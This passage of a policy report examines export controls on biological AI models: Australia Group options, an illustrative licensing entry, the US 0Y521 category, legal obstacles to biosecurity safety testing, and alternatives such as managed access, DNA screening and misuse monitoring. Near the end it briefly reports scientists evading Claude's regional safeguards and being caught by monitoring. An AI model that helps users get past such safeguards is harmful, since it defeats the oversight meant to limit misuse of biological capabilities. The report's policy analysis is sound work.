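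It would also be unclear whether the entry covered hosted models. The Australia Group defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission" of a listed item out of the country. If the Brazilian vaccine maker sent queries to a model in Copenhagen, the weights would stay in Denmark.

### A common reading of the existing entries

Members could agree that an existing entry already covers some models, instead of writing a new one. The software entry is hard to interpret this way because it is limited to software designed for listed synthesisers. The controls on technology are more promising. They cover information "directly associated with" a listed pathogen or toxin, if that information is specific and necessary for developing, producing or using the pathogen or toxin. The list's definition of development includes design research and design analysis, and technical data can take the form of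 "models" or "formulae".

The word "models" appears between "diagrams" and "formulae" in a list of engineering documents, so it was probably not meant to include neural networks. A better argument for applying the controls to AI models is based on what the models do, but like the American test for "required" technology, it would probably cover only models trained on a single listed agent, not Evo 2 or ESM3.

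Members may already interpret the rules differently. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) says that some states might control software that uses machine learning to predict protein structures or design molecules. It also suggests that a product such as an optimised DNA sequence could qualify for the exemption for basic scientific research, because it is usually at an early stage of development. A common interpretation would at least give companies the same answer in every member country.

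Members would need consensus on the reading but would not have to change the list. They could publish it in the group's control list handbook, an informal guide that the United States maintains. However, the reading would not bind national courts, which apply their own countries' laws. A court might well find that the word "necessary" excludes a model if a scientist could have done the same work without it. If members kept the reading confidential, exporters would have no fair warning. If they broadened it to include more models, it could easily cover ordinary tools for designing vaccines against listed viruses.

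### Guidance on the catch-all and hosted models

The Australia Group's guidelines require a catch-all control and also let a government treat an unlisted item as if it were listed. A member could already do this for a particular model if its national law allowed it, but members have no shared view of when they should.

Guidance could describe the warning signs in a request for a private model, such as a small food company that cannot explain why it needs a tool for designing viral proteins. It could also clarify when a foreign customer's use of a hosted model counts as an export. Brockmann and colleagues report that states interpret this differently for software that customers use through a website. Two members could therefore treat the same protein-design service in opposite ways.

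The EU and most members define technical assistance broadly enough to include "any other technical service". An automated answer from a model fits this definition poorly, but the company might need a licence if its scientists helped a foreign customer plan a project and choose among the model's designs. Many AI companies offer such help to large customers, so the guidance should cover it.

Members could also add certain biological models to the awareness-raising part of the equipment list, which requires no licences and includes small fermenters and crop-spraying drones with a payload of 20 litres or less. This modest step would put the subject in a public document that exporters read, and would let members try out a definition before attaching penalties to it.

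The Australia Group has published little guidance. Brockmann notes that its handbook is its main public guide, whereas the regimes for nuclear and conventional goods have published large collections of guidance. He recommends new guidance for start-ups and on intangible transfers, and this would suit many developers of biological models. Brockmann and colleagues cite a 2014 Canadian government evaluation that found raising awareness was a more cost-effective way to get organisations to follow biosecurity rules. The evaluation concerned a biosecurity programme, so it is only indirect evidence about software developers.

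Guidance would not be binding by itself, and it would help only companies that know something about their customers. Brockmann and colleagues examined this problem in cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments online and robots carry them out. They found few warning signs beyond requests for listed agents, especially when a customer wants to develop something new. A state weapons programme could also order through a real university. The operator of a hosted model would face a similar difficulty, although its logs could help investigators later.

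### Exchanging evaluations and refusals

Members could also share information without changing the control lists. A government that had tested a model could share the results with the group's technical experts. If a member blocked the export of a model under its catch-all controls, it could tell the others and ask them to consult it before approving a similar export. Members would have to extend the no-undercut rule to catch-all refusals, which it currently excludes.

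Member governments would first need a common way to identify a model. A fermenter can be identified by its manufacturer and model number, but a developer may release ten versions of the same weights in a year, some with different safeguards. Governments would also have to decide who could see the results. A detailed evaluation may contain a company's secrets or show an attacker which model to use, so governments might share only a short conclusion, which other members would have to trust without being able to check the test.

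This option would require governments to share information with one another, but might change nothing for exporters. It could fail because governments have little to share. Few can test biological models well, and members will rarely refuse exports that don't normally need a licence. More broadly, *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) reports that most states have not increased the resources of their export control authorities in line with their workload. A small licensing office that already struggles to assess exports of fermenters may have nobody who can understand a report on a protein model.

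Even so, exchanging evaluations is the best first step. Two of the Australia Group's listing factors concern a control's effectiveness and its cost, and members can't judge either without evidence about particular models. They could begin the exchange at the Bratislava meeting and write guidance at the same time. They should also start drafting a list entry before the evidence is complete, so that a standing rule is ready in time.

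### Who is inside the group?

All four options depend on which developers the members can reach. The table shows where some of the models discussed so far come from.

| Home of the developer | Examples | Position in the Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Evo 2, ESM3, Boltz-1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | Member |
| United Kingdom | AlphaFold 3 | Member |
| China | Protenix, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Qwen | Outside |
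| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, based on Qwen | Outside |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, now with a Qwen base | Outside, but uses the group's lists |

The Australia Group's membership covers the developers of specialised biological models fairly well. Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 all come from member states, as would many of their likely successors. Coverage of open general-purpose models is poor, because most of the leading ones come from China, which is not a member. The many smaller biological tools come from 76 countries, by the count that Chan and colleagues cite, and at least 34 of those countries must be outside the group.

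Unilateral adherence does little to fill this gap. A state that adheres gets briefings and offers of help, but no vote. Adherence by Albania and Montenegro helps control physical goods, which a smuggler might route through a port with weak controls. But model files can be sent over the internet, and neither country is known as a source of leading biological models.

Non-members could extend the reach of the controls by copying the Australia Group's lists. Singapore is a good example because it has its own AI developers, and its officials joined an outreach session at the 2025 plenary. But non-members copy only the text of the lists. If members agreed on a shared interpretation of the lists or exchanged information about refused export licences, this would stay within the group unless they published it or invited others to take part.

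China could adopt a similar control without becoming a member. It already licenses exports of biological items under its own rules. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items & Technology Import/Export License Catalogue* (2026) compares the Chinese catalogues for 2025 and 2026 and finds that officials reorganised the biological entries and made minor clarifications. They could presumably add a model too. The Australia Group has also dealt with China directly, for example during outreach visits in 2012–13. A Chinese rule on the most dangerous open models would do more to limit foreign availability than a dozen new adherents to the Group's rules.

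### The dispute over peaceful uses

China is unlikely to copy an entry that it regards as part of an unfair system. Brockmann explains that China's UN resolutions on "peaceful uses" also drew on wider complaints, including some about sanctions. Not all states close to the Australia Group have taken its side. Chile, which has said it intends to adhere, abstained on all three resolutions.

The objection that export controls deny technology to developing countries has a basis in Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in which the parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Australia Group members see export controls as their way of complying with Article III, which forbids them to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help any state acquire them.

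Members also deny that the controls do much harm. In 2024 the group declared that its activities "do not hinder legitimate trade", and it argues that suppliers sell sensitive goods more readily when they trust the buyer's controls. It offers to help other states draft and run their own controls. Brockmann adds that some research has found economic benefits for states that adopted comprehensive controls, because suppliers came to see them as safer partners.

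This reply works better for fermenters than for AI models. A laboratory in Kenya that cannot buy one company's fermenter may find another, or may get a licence after explaining its work. If members restricted an exceptionally good model for vaccine design, there might be no substitute, and few developing countries could afford to train one. Members promise in the guidelines not to impede cooperation that "could not contribute" to weapons, but almost any powerful biological model could contribute in some way, so the promise covers very few of them.

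Hosted access gives members a stronger answer to critics. The Kenyan laboratory could use the model through a service that verified its identity and refused dangerous requests, while the weights stayed with the developer. Scientists there would still be unable to inspect or retrain the model, so critics could fairly say that this is not the fullest possible exchange. Members could partly address this criticism by publishing how many requests from developing countries they approve and refuse, and how long each decision takes.

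Ignoring the dispute may set back members' efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Brockmann recounts that the group became a major point of contention in earlier talks on verifying the treaty. An unpopular entry on AI could make progress harder in the new talks on strengthening it.

### Other forums

Countries could discuss AI models through the Biological Weapons Convention. Its parties are considering one mechanism to review developments in science and technology and another for international cooperation. China and the United States both belong to the treaty, so governments that distrust the Australia Group might take a joint review seriously. But the review mechanism does not exist yet, and in June 2026 Australia Group members were still encouraging progress on both proposals, which date back to a 2022 review conference. A scientific review would also have no power to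 license exports, though it might help countries agree on which model abilities are dangerous.

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use technology, including computers. It might suit general-purpose models better, because they raise concerns well beyond biology. However, Russia is a member and can block consensus, while China is again outside. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) points to a summary of changes to the arrangement's lists as of 4 December 2025, so members can still agree on some changes. But the Australia Group specialises in biological weapons, and experts on them already meet there.

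The Global Partnership is a G7-led programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It pays for training and other practical help, and Australia Group members welcomed closer ties with it in 2026. It does not write control lists, but it could help states that copy the Australia Group's lists by paying for licensing officers' training or access to a testing laboratory. That would probably be a better use of its money than another set of principles.

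A few governments with leading developers could also act on their own. The United States and Britain, for example, could agree on a threshold within months and invite others later. EU states can already build on one another's national control lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a new collection of these lists in July. Each entry covers every destination outside the EU unless it specifies otherwise. If Germany listed a type of biological model, German exporters would need permission to send the weights to the United States as well as to China.

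Acting in a small group would be faster, but it would look even more like a club of rich countries. It would also take scarce experts away from the Australia Group. The best use of a small group would be to test a definition and then bring it to the Australia Group.

None of these arrangements would give Chinese and American officials a regular place to discuss biological export controls together, but unofficial talks can help prepare for such discussions. In February 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which called for joint assessments of the risks of combining AI and biology and for common standards on overseeing research that others could misuse. If experts from both countries agreed on how to test a model,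 each government could use the test under its own law without joining the other's export control system.

NTI and CACDA also want governments to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The US and Chinese governments may find this easier to accept than a licence for models, because neither would have to restrict its own AI companies. Screening would also apply to a dangerous design whichever country the model came from, and whether or not the model's weights were already public.

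## Drafting a narrow control, and what it would cost research and safety testing

A control on biological AI models can be narrow in five respects: the item it covers, the threshold that item must reach, the destinations that require a licence, the end users it singles out, and how long it lasts. It can be narrow in one respect and very broad in another. The June 2026 order, for example, covered only two models but applied to every foreign person.

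The entry below, written for this report, illustrates a control that is fairly narrow in all five respects. No government has proposed it, and the test it relies on does not exist yet.

> 1. This entry covers the weights of an AI model if (a) the developer trained the model with at least 10^23 operations, or on data listed in the annex, and (b) the model, without its safeguards, reaches the annex score on a test of how much it helps trained scientists with a new biological agent.
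> 2. The entry does not cover weights that score no higher than the best open-weight model on the current register.
> 3. Exporters need no licence to send covered weights to a recipient in an Australia Group participant, if the recipient undertakes in writing to keep them secure and not to pass them on.
> 4. The entry lapses three years after it takes effect unless the participants renew it.

Clause 1 covers only weights. It leaves out a model's outputs and the use of a hosted model, partly because the law on both is unsettled and partly because the operator of a hosted model can still refuse a request.

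Officials would use the number of operations and the list of data only to decide which models need testing. Without this filter, they would face too many false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If officials tested all 1,107 biological tools in the count that Chan and colleagues cite, they would flag about 55 harmless ones and perhaps no dangerous ones. If the filter cut the number to 40, they could expect about two false alarms.

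The largest version of Evo 2 and every leading general-purpose model would need a test, though the larger developers of general-purpose models already test for biological risk. RoseTTAFold would not need one. The annex could list data at the upper Biosecurity Data Levels, so that a small model trained on dangerous measurements would also need testing.

Clause 1 bases its threshold on how much a model helps experts, because such help is the best reason to require an export licence. The annex would have to specify the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and whether it may search the web.

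Clause 2 is there because a licence achieves little if the recipient can download an equally good model. Officials would keep the register, so a university would not have to test other people's models. If officials updated it only every six months, it could be almost six months out of date, which is longer than some estimates of how far open general-purpose models lag behind closed ones, so they should add any important open release as soon as they have tested it.

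Clause 3 would spare most collaboration between members. Its weakness is that a thief needs to find only one recipient with poor security, and a written promise doesn't guarantee that a recipient's server is secure. Officials could ask for evidence of the recipient's security arrangements, though this would mean more paperwork.

Because the Australia Group decides by consensus, a single member could keep an obsolete entry on the list by refusing to remove it. The expiry date in clause 4 prevents this, but it also lets a single member end a useful entry by refusing to renew it. The expiry date still seems the better choice, since 10^23 operations may be routine within three years.

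### A temporary category in American law

The United States could try out such an entry before the Australia Group agreed on one. Since 2012, BIS has had a holding category, 0Y521, for items that warrant control but match no existing entry. The Y stands for the letter for the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. The law firm Mayer Brown suggested in its alert on the June order that BIS could use this category for AI models once it had identified the technical parameters of concern. Every developer would then know the threshold, which is not the case when BIS writes privately to one company.

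BIS needs the agreement of the Departments of Defense and State to add an item. They must find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. Under the 2012 rule that created the category, exporters then need a licence to export the item to any country except Canada, and officials decide applications case by case. Exporters cannot appeal against the classification.

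The classification lasts for one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed a control to the relevant multilateral regime. Any further extension requires the Under Secretary who heads BIS to find that it serves national security or foreign policy. When BIS proposed the category, some commenters thought three years was too long for a temporary control. BIS replied that the regimes need time to consider a proposal, and that even three years might occasionally be too short.

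Some of these rules don't suit the illustrative entry well. The only automatic licence exception is for the American government's use, so BIS would need the other two departments' agreement to exempt transfers to Australia Group participants. Officials also judge applications by whether an export could destabilise a region's military balance, which is a poor test for a model that might help a small terrorist group.

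BIS would also have to choose between the two codes. If it classified weights as technology, under 0E521, giving them to a foreign employee in the United States would be a deemed export. If it classified them as software, under 0D521, the deemed-export rule would apply only if weights count as source code, and they may not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the category for neural-network software before. In January 2020 it added software for training a network to recognise objects in geospatial images, such as satellite photographs. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* lists four features, and the control covers only software that has all of them. One is a graphical interface for marking objects such as vehicles or houses. Requiring all four features made the control very narrow, but a developer could presumably have avoided it by leaving out the interface.

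The government proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The arrangement did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not discuss the proposal sufficiently in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS extended the classification twice, until 6 January 2023. A copy of the regulations from June 2026 shows no later extension, so the temporary control appears to have lapsed.

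The closest precedent in biology is a March 2013 rule in which BIS put certain biosensor systems and their software and technology into the category and asked for comments. One respondent objected to the lack of licence exceptions. This classification also expired after a year, and the items became EAR99 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014).

The category lets BIS impose a control quickly, but the control may not last. If BIS used it for model weights, the government would have to submit a proposal to the Australia Group within a year. That is feasible, since the government met the same deadline with the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an item classified in August 2016, according to a later rule. Getting the Australia Group to agree within three years would be harder.

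### Four transfers under the draft

A university group in Toronto has trained a protein model with 5 × 10^21 operations, using public data that the annex does not list. It wants to send the weights to a partner in Brazil, which is outside the Australia Group. The model is below the compute threshold and was trained on no listed data, so the university group can send the weights without a test or a licence.

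The weak point in this case is adaptation, because many groups start from an existing open model instead of training their own. Suppose the Toronto group had spent a week adapting the largest version of Evo 2. The draft does not specify whether the group must count the roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations used to train the original. If not, a company could adapt a powerful model and report only the small amount of extra training. But if the original training counts, every laboratory that adapts Evo 2 needs a test. The safer rule would count the original training, with a quick exemption for adaptations that use no listed data.

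In the second case, a company in Boston hosts a genome model that exceeds the annex score, and a customer in Kenya pays to send it queries. The company needs no licence under the draft because the weights stay in Boston. It would need a licence to put a copy of the weights on a server in Singapore to give Asian customers faster answers. A copy in Ireland would be exempt if the data centre there gave the written undertaking. Encrypting the Singapore copy would probably not remove the need for a licence, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

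The draft is weak here because the customer may get all the help they need from the model's answers. It relies on the company to check its customers and refuse dangerous requests but does not require it to do either.

In the third case, a developer in California is about to post the weights of a model that exceeds the annex score. American export rules don't cover published material, and the Australia Group exempts it too, so the developer needs no licence. This is the most serious gap in the draft, and clause 2 makes it worse. Suppose the annex score is 70, the best open model scores 65, and two private models score 78 and 82. Both private models need a licence. If the developer of the model scoring 82 posts its weights, the best open score rises to 82, and the model scoring 78 no longer needs a licence.

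Governments could close this gap by removing the exemption for models above the threshold, but the control would then face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

In the last case, an AI company in San Francisco hires a virologist from Singapore to test an unreleased general-purpose model. She sends it questions but does not get the weights, so the draft requires no licence. If she needed the weights, for example to check whether further training could restore a dangerous ability, the company might need a licence to give them to her. It would not need one for a British colleague who gave the undertaking.

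The weak point is that the model's answers to her questions may already be controlled technology under existing rules. The draft would require more such tests without changing those rules.

### How existing rules hinder safety testing

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argued in December 2025 that American export law already makes it harder to test AI models for biological risks. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. For example, experts in the United States, Switzerland and Britain co-wrote a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in DNA order screening and helped fix them.

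Testers write prompts about dangerous agents, collect the model's answers and write reports on them. Any of these may contain controlled information, so sharing them with a foreign colleague in the same office may be a deemed export. The exclusion for published information often does not apply, because companies keep test results confidential.

The difficulty depends partly on which rules apply. Under the EAR, testers can share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence. The State Department's arms rules, ITAR, require approval for almost any transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents. A British expert might therefore need approval to read some parts of a test report but not others.

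Companies try to finish their tests in weeks, but approval often takes longer. When it does, a company can delay its release, leave foreign experts out of the test or risk breaking the law. Multi-year approvals help a company that plans ahead, but not one that suddenly needs a particular specialist.

Another EAR rule forbids Americans anywhere in the world to provide a service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think that good-faith testing should not count as such a service, which seems right, but BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote. Breaking the rule carries a prison sentence, so a researcher who tries to prevent misuse by getting a model to describe a step towards a weapon might reasonably worry.

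OpenAI had raised the problem with the White House a few weeks earlier, in a letter of 27 October 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked for general authorisations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so that companies could share controlled information with vetted staff without applying for individual licences. Alternatively, Lehane proposed that BIS and its State Department counterpart confirm that companies need no authorisation for this work.

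OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster approval. Neither its letter nor the article by Bloomfield and colleagues names a test that the rules delayed or spoiled. The legal problem is real, but its practical effect is hard to estimate.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the two agencies to publish guidance on which licences testers should use and to guarantee response times for applications. The guidance would confirm that good-faith testing does not break the rule on Americans' services. They also propose a safe harbour, an exemption that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without a separate licence each time. The agencies could limit the exemption to people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records for officials to inspect and regular audits.

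It is unclear whether BIS has acted on these proposals. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic made the problem worse for two weeks, during which the company needed a licence to give its foreign staff access to Mythos 5. These staff presumably included people who worked on the model's safety.

Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, its developer may be liable for an unlicensed export. That risk gives developers a reason to test what their models will reveal. The incentive depends on treating a model's answer as an export, which is legally uncertain. A safe harbour need not weaken the incentive, because it could exempt testing and work on safeguards while leaving developers liable for what a model reveals after release.

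Governments should create this safe harbour before they adopt an entry that requires testing. The illustrative entry could also have a fifth clause:

> 5. Exporters need no licence to give an approved tester access to covered weights solely to evaluate the model or improve its safety.

The Singaporean virologist could then work with the weights if the government had approved her. Her access to the model's answers would still depend on changes to the older rules.

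### Costs to open biological research

There is little direct evidence of how much the control would hinder biologists, because no government has run a licensing system for biological model weights. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an engineering biology consortium, considers how proposed safeguards would affect beneficial research. EBRC expects design tools to matter for vaccines, agriculture, new materials and precision medicine, and argues for safeguards in proportion to the risk, which favours a narrow control over a broad one.

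Exporters would probably need few licences, because the illustrative entry might cover only a few models. But many more groups would have to find out whether the entry applied to them. A small laboratory would need to record its training compute and check its data against the annex. A larger group might have to wait for a test, and a three-month delay could let a competitor publish first. Some universities would probably hold back models that the entry does not cover, because they would rather lose a collaboration than risk a penalty.

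The control would hinder some researchers more than others. Axios reports that Anthropic does not make protein design and some other research biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model. Outside biologists already cannot download that model's weights, so requiring a licence to export them would affect these biologists little. A university group that usually posts its work publicly would lose much more if the control also covered publication.

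Part of that loss would be in safety research. Outside researchers could test the limits of Evo 2's data filtering because the weights were public. If the weights had been private, the developers might have had a less accurate idea of how well the filtering worked.

Restricting public resources could also slow science, as Axios points out. Steph Guerra of RAND told the outlet that she wants large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most relevant to misuse. Tiered access would leave most researchers unaffected, but scientists who study dangerous pathogens, including those developing vaccines against them, would face the most checks.

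### Alternatives to an export licence

An export control on weights usually does not affect an attacker in the developer's own country. Other safeguards can cover attackers at home and abroad.

RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that would reinforce one another. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including with safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones. Another would expand screening of materials that could go into a biological weapon and of the customers who buy them. Three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

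RAND finds that different attackers call for different measures. Cutting off materials or information may stop a person with little money or expertise. A state or well-funded group may find another route, so making an attack more costly or more likely to be traced may be more effective. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the report as finding that such groups "might be immune to access controls".

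This is a problem for the illustrative entry, because its threshold concerns how much a model helps trained scientists, and many of the scientists best able to use that help work for states or well-funded groups. The entry is most likely to stop a foreign group that has expertise but cannot train a comparable model or steal the weights. Such groups may exist, but they are probably a small part of the threat.

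The table gives the author's rough assessment of how the main alternatives would affect three kinds of attacker.

| Measure | Attacker in the developer's country | Small group abroad | Foreign state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for weights | Usually no effect | Could delay access to a private model | Little effect if the state can train or steal a model |
| Managed access | Could refuse or limit use | Could refuse or limit use | Weaker, because a real university can act as cover |
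| DNA synthesis screening | Could stop an order | Depends on the suppliers available | Little effect if the state makes its own DNA |
| Misuse monitoring | Could detect use of a hosted model | Could detect use of a hosted model | No effect if the state runs its own model |

Under **managed access**, the developer controls who can use a model and how. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes tiers of access that would leave the great majority of tools open. A developer could apply the same checks to users in Boston and Brazil, and could later withdraw access from either if the model was hosted.

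Managed access does not need agreement among 42 states, but someone has to pay for the servers and identity checks. A university group can avoid both costs by posting the weights. Governments could make managed access more attractive by funding a shared platform, which would probably work better than asking every laboratory to build its own.

DNA synthesis screening puts a check between a digital design and the physical DNA. Under the American policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service, these suppliers must verify the customer and the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology still has to develop standards for testing the suppliers.

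A buyer without federal funding can still look for a supplier that does not screen. A group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers has asked Congress to make screening mandatory for both DNA and equipment. Even then, current screening tools might not recognise dangerous sequences designed by AI models. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists of sequences will be inadequate once people can easily design new organisms, though it considered such design well beyond the AI systems available when it was written.

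DNA suppliers could check more than the sequence ordered. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends screening metadata or audit logs before DNA synthesis. If designs came with reliable records of how they were produced, suppliers could look more closely at orders without them. However, an attacker who used an open model on a private computer might be able to forge the record.

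An operator can monitor a hosted model for suspicious use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a group of scientists' use of Claude. The scientists had evaded safeguards, including some meant to keep out users from certain regions, but Anthropic still detected them, so monitoring can catch some people who get past a location check. However, Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and monitoring for suspicious biology will also flag legitimate scientists.

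A person might question AI models from two companies, order DNA from a third and buy equipment from a fourth. Each company might reasonably consider its part harmless, but their combined information may reveal more. RAND therefore wants a shared system for collecting warning signs, although researchers may object if it exposes their unpublished work.

RAND also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone, so the alternatives need international cooperation too. Governments should still prioritise DNA screening and managed access over a licence for weights, because both can reduce the risk from domestic attackers while other countries decide whether to join.
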